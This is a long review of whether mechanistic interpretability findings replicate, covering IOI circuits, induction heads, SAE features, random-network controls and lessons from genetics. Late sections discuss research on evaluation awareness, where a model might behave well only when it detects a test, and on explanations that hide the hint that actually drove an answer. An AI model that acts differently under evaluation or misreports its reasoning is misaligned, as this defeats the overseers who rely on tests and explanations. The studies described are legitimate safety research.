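Looking inside a network doesn't always settle which explanation of its behaviour is correct. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested two strategies in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One was to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what it computes. The other was to start with a possible algorithm and look for it in the network. Both left several incompatible explanations that passed the field's usual tests. Using larger networks or changing the training didn't remove the problem, though these networks were still tiny compared with a language model.

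Méloux and colleagues, who also worked on that paper, do not claim that their later results prove non-identifiability. Circuits that change when the data change are consistent with it, but noise would also change them.

Whether researchers can identify the right explanation also depends on what they can measure. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two networks of four units, one with loops and one a simple chain. The two respond identically to every input at a given delay, so no number of experiments on those inputs and outputs could tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. *how far can observation take us*, a forum post, similarly found that inputs and outputs weren't enough to choose between circuits, even with inputs far from the training data.

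Another way to avoid the problem is to make a claim that doesn't require a unique answer. "These two heads are the circuit" is false if another pair works equally well, but "some pair of heads is enough" is still true. Before running their tests, He and colleagues registered claims of the second kind about seven language models, along with the number of tests each claim would need. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims they tested. Each claim, taken separately, had at most a 5% chance of being confirmed if it was false.

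### The same recipe, trained again

He and colleagues also ran what is probably the most direct replication of IOI in new training runs. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, so their right answers differ. They copied the outputs of a few heads at the last token from one prompt into the other. If this made the other name the more likely of the two on more than 90% of pairs, they counted the set of heads as sufficient.

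GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, which Stanford researchers had trained from different random seeds, needed two each. The ten runs of Pythia-160m varied more, though all of them did the task with 91% to 99% accuracy. One head was enough in two runs, while four runs needed two heads and three runs needed three heads. In the remaining run, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads.

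Some of this variation comes from the 90% cut-off, since a head that works on 89% of pairs fails and one that works on 91% passes. But the best single head switched the answer on 99.4% of pairs in one run and only 23.6% in another, a difference that would show up under any reasonable cut-off.

Whether the result replicates therefore depends on the claim. The claim that one head is enough held in two of ten runs, while the claim that five or fewer are enough held in all ten. The latter gives a lower bound of 74% on the share of runs with this training recipe in which five or fewer heads are enough. The test covers only heads that act at the last token, so it can't show whether earlier steps, such as detecting the repeated name, also vary. All ten networks could follow the same procedure but divide its final step among different numbers of heads.

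The number can even change within a run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, the best single head could switch the answer on 93% of pairs at its peak, but this later dropped to 29%. Over the same period, from step 20,000 onwards, the model's accuracy was never below 94%. A researcher who studied one checkpoint might have reported a one-head circuit that someone studying a later checkpoint would have failed to replicate.

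Small samples of prompts make such errors more likely. He and colleagues tested 855 claims that one head fewer would be enough. All of the claims were false for every set of heads the search had proposed, but 151 appeared to be true when they judged them on the same 256 pairs the search had used. This is a version of the winner's curse from genetics. The search picks the sets that look best on those pairs, and some of them look good partly by luck.

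Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared individual attention heads instead of circuits. They trained 26 types of small language model, most of them 50 times each and those the size of GPT-2 small five times each. They then matched each head with the head in the same layer of another run whose attention pattern was most similar. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth.

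Heads in the middle layers were also the least like their neighbours within the same network, which complicates the comparison between runs because a head that resembles many others is easier to match. Two heads can also attend to the same places but pass on different information. Using a version of the training algorithm that shrinks the weights in a separate operation at each step made heads in the deeper models more consistent between runs, without making the models noticeably worse.

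The type of attention head seems to replicate better than its position in the network. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, each trained from several seeds. These heads developed in very similar ways across runs, but their positions were less consistent. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a statement about a particular numbered neuron is usually at the wrong level for a scientific theory, because it describes a detail of one network.

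### Other sizes and other families

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the IOI circuit in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used an automated method to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of each model's performance, and repeated the search at checkpoints throughout training. They then checked what the heads in the circuits did, using a form of patching similar to Wang and colleagues'.

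The same general procedure, including name mover heads, appeared across model sizes. These heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the models learned the task. Individual heads sometimes lost their roles later in training and others took over, but the procedure stayed the same. Larger models had larger circuits.

Copy suppression heads do the same thing in both models, but their effect on the task did change. They work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia, because there they mostly suppress the name that occurs twice, which is the wrong answer.

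This result, from a different team using a different search method on a different model family, is good evidence that the IOI circuit is more than an accident of GPT-2 small. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because the Pythia models share their design and training data and so are not independent.

A circuit can also differ between prompts within one model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt that a model got right, using a method that follows signals between components without patching. The circuits fell into groups that depended strongly on name order in GPT-2 and more on the wording of the sentence in Pythia. Many signals appeared in several groups, so the groups were not wholly separate mechanisms. But an IOI circuit averaged over many prompts may combine several variations.

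Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports much less agreement between three models with about a billion active parameters. Xu picked out heads by what they attended to, then ablated each group and measured how often the right name was still the model's top choice. A different group mattered most in each model:

- in Pythia, ablating heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points;
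- in OLMo, ablating S-inhibition heads lowered it by 32 points;
- in OLMoE, ablating name movers lowered it by 18 points.

In Pythia, ablating the name movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points. When Xu ablated them together with the S-inhibition heads, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model preferred the wrong name on average. We'd expect this if one group can partly make up for the loss of the other, so although the first result seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, the two studies may be compatible.

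There is also reason to be cautious about Xu's results. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57% of the time and concludes that it can't do the task. Wang and colleagues, and He and colleagues, both found that it prefers the right name about 99% of the time with very similar sentences. Something probably went wrong in Xu's measurement, and until someone finds out what, it's hard to know whether it also affected the results for the other models.

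### Induction heads

The induction head is the best-replicated finding about language model circuits. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, so the induction head can find a token that followed A and copy it.

Researchers first described induction heads in two-layer models and have since found them in many larger ones. Tigges and colleagues found that they appeared in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens of training, which matched earlier work. Xu also found them in OLMo and OLMoE. Mechanistic Validity rates the evidence for induction heads above the evidence for the IOI circuit, partly because many studies have replicated them.

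It helps that the claim is easy to test. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines an induction head by its behaviour, so anyone can give a new model a repeated sequence of random tokens and see whether any heads continue it. The definition isn't tied to a layer, a number of heads or a particular network. The IOI circuit, by contrast, is a list of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, so another network can only have a similar circuit.

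The same paper also argued that induction heads play a major role not just in copying but in in-context learning in general, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. This broader claim has held up less well. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with heads that produce function vectors, the directions that represent a task. It found that the two kinds are distinct, although a head that scores highly as one tends to score highly as the other. Biderman and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise that task in their weights. They also cite work in which in-context learning was limited to an early stage of training.

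The finding that induction heads exist has replicated, but researchers have revised their ideas about what the heads contribute. Induction heads are part of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, but in Xu's three models, ablating them lowered IOI accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Finding an induction head in a new model therefore doesn't tell us which tasks it matters for. Researchers would have to test that in each model, and allow for the possibility that other heads compensate when it is ablated.

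## Do features replicate, and do they also appear in random networks?

Attention heads exist before anyone studies them, but SAE features are produced by training an SAE on a network's activations. So features can fail to replicate even when the network and the text stay the same. A feature also needs a label, which can be wrong even if the feature replicates every time.

### How a feature gets its label

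An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model write each feature's label, based on the passages that activate the feature most. To score a label, they give it to a language model along with new passages and ask the model to predict which ones activate the feature. They may also steer the network by adding the feature's direction to the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected from the label.

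The choice of text can mislead researchers about what a neuron responds to. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. Within one dataset, a neuron's top sentences often had an obvious theme, but in another dataset, the same neuron's top sentences could have a different, equally obvious theme. They called this an interpretability illusion and attributed it partly to each dataset covering only a small part of what people can write in English.

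SAE features can have the same problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. It identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that the feature is more active on a random sentence with the phrase than on a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature wasn't active on the French phrase. The label was too broad, which English text alone couldn't have shown.

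The model that writes the feature descriptions also makes plain mistakes. In a dataset about countries, another feature identified the Italian items with an AUC of 0.989, but the model labeled it "names of researchers and scientific authors".

A label can score well on average even if most of the passages a researcher picks out with it don't activate the feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) scored each label on 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that didn't. The average score for a standard SAE was 90%. Suppose a label is right about 90% of each kind, and one ordinary passage in 100 activates the feature. Out of 10,000 ordinary passages, a researcher using the label would pick out 90 that activate the feature and 990 that don't, so only 8% of the chosen passages would activate it. The same arithmetic made most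 candidate-gene findings false.

Steering tests what a direction does to the output, which may differ from what activates the feature. Like ablation, strong steering can change the output for unrelated reasons.

### Same network, different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160m. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same text in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

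Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other and maximizes the average similarity. They ran it once on the features' encoder directions, which determine when each feature is active, and once on their decoder directions, which are what each feature adds to the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

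Two random directions in this layer's 768 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine threshold of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, is stricter than it may look. Even the best match among 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15, so chance can't explain the matches.

By this criterion, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while more features reduced it.

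Many, but not all, of the unshared features were hard to interpret. One was described as "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a score of 0.865. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and seemed to respond to small groups of characters inside longer words. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same feature.

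In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured a replication rate for each feature. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average rate was about 75%. About 52% of features were "stable", meaning they appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were "unstable", appearing in at most 5%. Replication looks higher here than in Paulo and Belrose's results, but these SAEs had half as many features and the criterion ignored encoder directions.

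Unstable features also contribute less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, and removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to both. Automatic descriptions of unstable features used the word "substring" more often (39%, compared with 11% for stable features) and "phrase" less often (4%, compared with 32%).

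This is fairly good news for SAEs, because the features that fail to replicate are mostly rare and unimportant. But all 96 runs used the same copy of GPT-2 and the same text in the same order, so a feature could appear in every run and still be missing from a GPT-2 retrained from scratch.

### Why some features don't come back

Some instability may come from non-identifiability. Suppose part of a network's activity varies within a plane, and an SAE has to cover that plane with 20 directions. Many different sets of 20 would do this about equally well, so the individual features may not replicate across runs even though the plane does.

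Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data. They made 80 features that pointed in general directions and 20 that lay in a single plane, then trained SAEs on sums of eight features at a time. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the other 20 had a replication rate of about 25%.

In GPT-2, the main directions among one run's unstable features accounted for other runs' unstable features almost as well as for its own. However, these features spread across roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so they occupy far more dimensions than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism explains every unstable feature. Where it does explain them, researchers could report the space instead of the individual features, much as geneticists report a region of the genome when they can't tell which variant in it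 matters.

Researchers have also tried to make features more stable. The main experiments in both papers used TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active features for each token. Older SAEs, which penalise the total size of the αs, are more consistent. In GPT-2, 81% of their features were stable and 0.3% were unstable. But with a similar number of active features, they explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling the features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and building a new SAE from the features that replicated most often. After a little more training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE.

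Stability alone doesn't make a feature true, because reusing the same seed would make every run identical. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind used a single seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its large public collection. Other researchers had found matching features in neighbouring layers of the Gemma models, and some of those matches may come from the shared starting point. This is plausible because Korznikov and colleagues observed that many feature directions are still close to their random starting values when the training error levels off.

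### Do features beat simpler methods?

If SAEs find the concepts a network uses, their features should make some practical tasks easier. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. They compared probes that used SAE features with five ordinary methods that used the activations directly.

Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method for each task on one set of examples and scored it on another, to avoid the winner's curse. They tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the final score. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some training labels were wrong.

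Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used every token in a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that using every token raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6% when the ordinary probes still used only the last token. The rate fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use every token too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report that promising results like this one repeatedly disappeared once they had worked hard enough on the alternative.

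At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. The SAEs did worse, which is partly why the team made basic SAE research a lower priority. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that it now favours work it can test on practical tasks.

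These results are stronger evidence against SAEs as a tool than against the existence of the features. A probe with enough examples can learn whatever direction the task requires, so even a perfect list of the network's concepts might not help much. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' results favours SAEs. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the combined vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature matched the vote more often than an ordinary probe trained on the labels, although the two were about equally accurate overall.

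### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They labelled and scored a sample of 100 features from each SAE. Features from the trained networks had clearly better scores than those from the random networks in the smallest models, but similar scores in the largest.

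One reason is that a random network treats the same word in the same way every time. "Paris" gets a meaningless list of numbers, but always the same list, so an SAE can learn a feature for it. The layers that follow need not destroy this pattern. Multiplying an activation *h* = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … by any matrix of weights *W* gives

*Wh* = α₁(*W*φ₁) + α₂(*W*φ₂) + …

The αs are the same even though the directions have changed, so an SAE trained on the new activations could find features active on exactly the same words. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but Heap and colleagues' experiments with small artificial networks suggest that random layers roughly preserve this structure and may even make it clearer.

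Another test used a version of the trained model in which every token, such as "Paris", got new random numbers each time it appeared. The scores fell to about chance, which shows that the scoring method doesn't always give high scores. It needs consistent input to do so, and a random network provides that.

A feature in a random network can be real. If it is labeled "percent signs" and is active on percent signs, the label is correct. The percent signs are in the input text, and the random network preserves information about them, so the feature is not evidence that the network learned anything.

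Heap and colleagues claim only that the average label score often fails to distinguish trained networks from random ones, not that the two have the same features. They did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features there depend more on meaning than on particular words. In random networks most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues found another difference. When they trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, label scores could still be high, but few features were stable from one seed to the next.

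Probes have a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a BERT with random weights. Correcting for multiple tests wouldn't remove this result, because a random network's activations still carry some information about which words are in a review.

The paper therefore compares trained models with random ones instead of with guessing. For 100 random networks, the p-value is

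*p* = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / 101

Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

A third test, on Pythia-160m, used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the model assigns to tokens before the first layer, explained about 45% of the variation. Activations that had passed through random layers explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what the embeddings contained.

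### Random dictionaries

An SAE can also be partly random while the network is fully trained. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder directions were fixed at random values. In the second, the encoder directions were. In the third, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

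The third version nearly matched the standard SAEs. It explained 79% of the variation in the activations, versus 85% for the standard SAEs, and its labels scored 88%, versus 90%. It did as well or better in a test of editing facts, in which researchers change a few features to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan without changing what language Parisians speak.

But the directions in this version aren't entirely random, because its rule lets a direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The versions with fixed directions are a fairer test of random features, and they did worse. They explained only 58% to 60% of the variation, and with fixed decoder directions the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the standard SAE. So SAE training does find something that random directions lack, but a researcher who looked only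 at label scores might miss it.

Fixed random directions did match the standard SAE on one test of how well the best single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment or language. Both were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Geneticists face the same problem when they test a million variants.

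Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features either. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

### Flexible maps

Interventions can also succeed on a random network if the method is flexible enough, even though they may seem safer than labels and probes because they change the network and check what happens.

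*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies causal abstraction, in which researchers propose an algorithm and look for its steps inside a network. For IOI, the proposed algorithm records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses this to choose the answer. The researchers train a map from a layer's activations to new variables, some of which should hold the record of the order. If they copy those variables from one sentence into another and map the result back to activations, the network should give the answer that the algorithm predicts.

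Most researchers use linear maps. Sutter and colleagues also tried using neural networks as the maps, and these gave the predicted answer 100% of the time in randomly initialised Pythia models. Those models can't do the task, so the success must have come from the maps. A random network keeps nearly all the information about its input, so a flexible map can work out the order of the names and then find activations that produce the desired output.

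Sutter and colleagues also proved that, with no limit on the map's complexity and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be mapped onto any network that does the task. Finding such a map is therefore no evidence that the network uses that algorithm. Linear maps were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, so they are much more informative, provided the network stores information linearly.

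### Choosing a control

Each control changes one thing and keeps the rest, so the right one depends on the claim:

| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Does the result depend on anything the network learned? |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Did the network already have it in the embeddings? |
| One layer reset to random weights | Does it depend on what that layer learned? |
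| Partly trained checkpoint | Was it there before the network could do the task? |
| Random direction of equal size | Would any change this large have the same effect? |
| SAE with fixed random directions | Did the SAE have to learn its directions to get this score? |

Heap and colleagues gave their random weights the same average and spread as the trained ones, and got results closer to the trained network's than those from Pythia's actual starting weights. A researcher who uses only the starting weights may therefore pick a control that is too easy to beat. Resetting one layer may instead make a result disappear even if it never depended on what that layer had learned, because the unfamiliar input can disrupt later layers, as it can in zero ablation.

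Training checkpoints are useful if a researcher knows when an ability appeared. Pythia-410m began to do IOI around step 3,000. Sutter and colleagues' most flexible map worked almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the first, while the linear map's success rose roughly in line with the model's performance. Only the linear result could be related to how the model learned the task.

Whichever control researchers choose, the strength of the evidence depends on how far the result exceeds the control's. Suppose 95% of features that reflect learning would pass a labelling test, and 85% of features from a random network also pass. Passing then multiplies the odds that a feature reflects learning by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1. If only 5% of the random network's features passed, the factor would be 19. The same reasoning applies when random DNA is the control for biochemical activity.

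A label should therefore predict a feature's activity in new kinds of text, including near misses such as "kitchen" or the French for "living room", and do so better than labels for features in a random network. Researchers who claim that the feature is a natural unit should also show that it reappears in training runs with other seeds. To claim that the network uses the feature, they should show that changing it has the predicted effect, and a larger effect than changing a random direction by the same amount.

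A feature can fail the first of these tests and still pass the last. For example, trained and random networks may both have a feature for percent signs, with equally good labels, but only the trained network can use it to predict the next word.

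## Which of the genetic safeguards suit claims about circuits and features?

Interpretability researchers have some large advantages over geneticists. They can copy a network exactly, record every number it computes, change any part of it and run the same input again. Controls also take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that some need only one extra run of the network, and that 20 random controls are enough for a p-value below 0.05, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

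But geneticists can sample a country's population, while there is no natural population of models, only those that companies and researchers chose to train. Several explanations of a network can also be equally good, whereas a genetic variant either affects a trait or doesn't, even if nobody can tell which variant in a region is responsible.

Because of these differences, some safeguards work better for networks than for people, and others work worse:

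| Safeguard in genetics | Counterpart for networks | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | Correction for every component or feature tested | Partly. The number of possible tests has no limit, and almost everything has some effect |
| Larger samples | More prompts or more models | Partly. More prompts reduce only random error |
| Independent replication | New prompts, training runs, model families and teams | Partly. There is no population of models to generalise to |
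| Correction for ancestry | Prompts matched or balanced for wording and format | Fully, and often more easily |
| Comparison with random genes | Random components, scrambled labels, random networks | Fully |
| Preregistration | Predictions and analysis fixed in advance | Partly. Researchers can run the experiment before registering it |
| Shared data | Shared weights, prompts, code and scores | Fully for open models, hardly at all for closed ones |
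| Rules for causal claims | Stated assumptions behind each causal claim | Probably fully, though nobody has measured the benefit |

### Four kinds of error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which a claim about a network can go wrong:

- estimation error, where the result reflects the particular prompts, random seed or settings, or a failure to correct for many tests;
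- poor fit, where even the best explanation of the kind considered describes the network badly;
- non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well;
- a mismatch between the claim and what the researcher measured.

Increasing the number of IOI prompts from 100 to 10,000 cuts the random error to a tenth. But if the best ten-head circuit reproduces only 60% of the network's performance, the larger sample only makes that 60% estimate more precise. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, each will still look like a complete explanation. And if a probe can read a name that the network never uses, the extra prompts will make the estimate of the probe's accuracy more precise without showing whether the network uses the name.

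These other errors need different remedies. Researchers can address poor fit by considering richer explanations and reporting how much remains unexplained. They can use control networks to detect many mismatches, such as a probe that works equally well on a network that has learned nothing. The remedy for non-identifiability depends on the cause. If a method is flexible enough to fit almost anything, researchers should restrict the explanations they allow. If the network has several routes to the answer, they need more targeted interventions to tell the routes apart. If neither remedy works, they should report every explanation that fits.

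Candidate-gene studies suffered mostly from estimation error, so strict thresholds and large samples helped geneticists a lot. These safeguards will probably help interpretability less.

### Strict thresholds and larger samples

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied a correction for multiple testing to an SAE trained on Pythia-70m. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features and looked for ones that help predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The method creates a "knockoff" of each feature, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the reviews. A feature passes if a classifier relies on it much more than on its knockoff. With the expected share of false positives limited to 10%, 129 features passed.

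Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but they may have effects too small for the test to detect. The 10% limit also depends on assuming that the features' activations follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for features that are often exactly zero. A feature that passes is associated with sentiment, but this doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

The genome-wide threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ doesn't transfer to interpretability. Geneticists can use the same threshold for every trait because the number of independent common variants in the genome is fixed. Interpretability researchers can always train a larger SAE or invent another task, so they can only correct for the tests they ran, and readers have to trust that they reported every test.

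A strict significance threshold also does little good when almost every component has some effect. If ablating a head changes the score by an average of 0.01 standard deviations, about 300,000 prompts would give an even chance of passing the genome-wide threshold, and a program can generate that many from templates in moments. With enough prompts, nearly every head would pass. It makes more sense to require a minimum effect size, or an effect clearly larger than that of comparable random heads.

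Better estimation methods can partly substitute for larger samples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) improves a popular method that scores an edge by gradually changing the input from an altered prompt to the normal one. The older method multiplies the total change in the edge's activation by the output's average sensitivity to it. The new version multiplies the change at each step by the sensitivity at that step, then adds the results. Suppose there are two steps. In the first, the activation stays still while the sensitivity is 10, and in the second, it rises by 1 while the sensitivity is 1. The old method gives a score of 5.5, while the new one gives 1, the amount the activation actually contributed.

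Wu and colleagues searched for circuits in four samples of 1,000 prompts. Across samples, the new method's circuits overlapped at least as much as the old method's, and often more. The new method reduces estimation error, but the circuits still changed when the prompts were worded differently.

### Replication in other models

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what happens without agreed rules for replication. Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of how networks learn group operations, such as combining rotations. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made their results impossible to compare. Geneticists had the same trouble before they agreed on criteria in 2007.

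Some researchers now include replications in their own papers. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) studied Mamba-2, a language model with a different design from GPT-2, and repeated 102 of its measurements on a second collection of text. The paper reports that one finding, about how the model handles line breaks, held only for the original collection.

Automation could make such checks much more common. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), AI agents try to replicate ten well-known results. Evaluators run the resulting code as well as judging the written report, then answer yes-or-no questions about whether the work is coherent, reproducible and likely to generalise. This should catch bugs and exaggerated write-ups, but rerunning an analysis on the same network can't show whether a circuit would form again.

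Replication in newly trained networks can show whether a finding holds beyond one network, as the work on IOI by He and colleagues did, but only for the training recipes tested. Replication therefore transfers only partly from genetics to interpretability, and researchers should say which models they mean to generalise to.

### Prompt templates as ancestry

Prompts from different sources, such as exam questions and casual conversation, differ in wording and format. These differences can mislead researchers just as differences in ancestry mislead geneticists.

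Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, is a good example. This ability matters for safety because a model that has it could behave well only during tests. Researchers have looked for it by training probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. But test prompts usually come from benchmarks, with a fixed layout and multiple-choice options, while ordinary prompts look like conversation, so a probe could succeed by detecting the layout.

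Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The ordinary probe learned to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' questions, which Devbunova had matched for length. Another language model then rewrote users' questions in benchmark format, without any suggestion that they were tests. Devbunova also trained a balanced probe on both kinds of prompt in both formats. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

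| Prompts | Ordinary probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Users' questions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' questions in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Test material in conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The ordinary probe looked almost perfect on the kinds of prompt it was trained on, but it was detecting format. Rewriting users' questions in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

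This is like a genetic study in which every patient comes from the north and every healthy person from the south. No statistical correction can separate genetic differences linked to the disease from those linked to the region, because the data include no healthy northerners. Geneticists would have to recruit some, but interpretability researchers can write the missing prompts, so this safeguard transfers well.

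The balanced probe's success is harder to interpret. The conversational test material was opening lines from a collection of dialogues, which don't obviously look like tests. Since the training and test prompts came from the same four collections, the probe may have learned to recognise the collections. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the prompts are only stand-ins for the intended categories, and doesn't claim that the model lacks evaluation awareness.

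Other researchers have used similar controls. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched for style, length and topic, much like comparing siblings. The pairs still differ in words that suggest a test, so the probe might detect those words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared sentences in which a model mentions being tested with others of the same length and format. It also avoided putting sentences from the same prompt in both the training and test sets, as a geneticist might do with relatives.

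Templates affect circuits too. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 small has to match a verb to its subject, and found a circuit for each sentence. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group shared many edges, but circuits from different groups shared almost none. Circuits for the IOI and Greater-Than tasks also depended on the template.

A search that averages over templates can therefore report a circuit that no prompt uses. Suppose 80% of prompts rely on head A and 20% on head B. Their average scores might be 0.8 and 0.2, and the search will report either A alone or both. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid this by grouping prompts that the model seems to process in the same way, then finding a circuit for each group. Circuits can also change when researchers swap examples for equivalent ones,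 and *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees of stability against such changes.

Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. This may be too pessimistic, since their own templates fell into only two groups, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. Researchers should report which templates a circuit covers and test it on others.

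### Random sets and scrambled labels

Border and colleagues showed how weak candidate genes were by comparing them with other genes. Researchers can likewise compare a head, direction or network with random ones, but the control must match the real one in every respect except the one the claim is about.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether a model, when it explains an answer, uses the information that led to the answer. Before each multiple-choice question, the prompt stated that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made that answer more common by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert.

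Eftekharizadeh found a direction in one model's activations that predicted very accurately which option the expert had named. Changing the activations along that direction altered the model's next-word probabilities at the start of its explanation. This had a larger effect than using a matched random direction in all three random seeds, so a study with only that control could have reported success.

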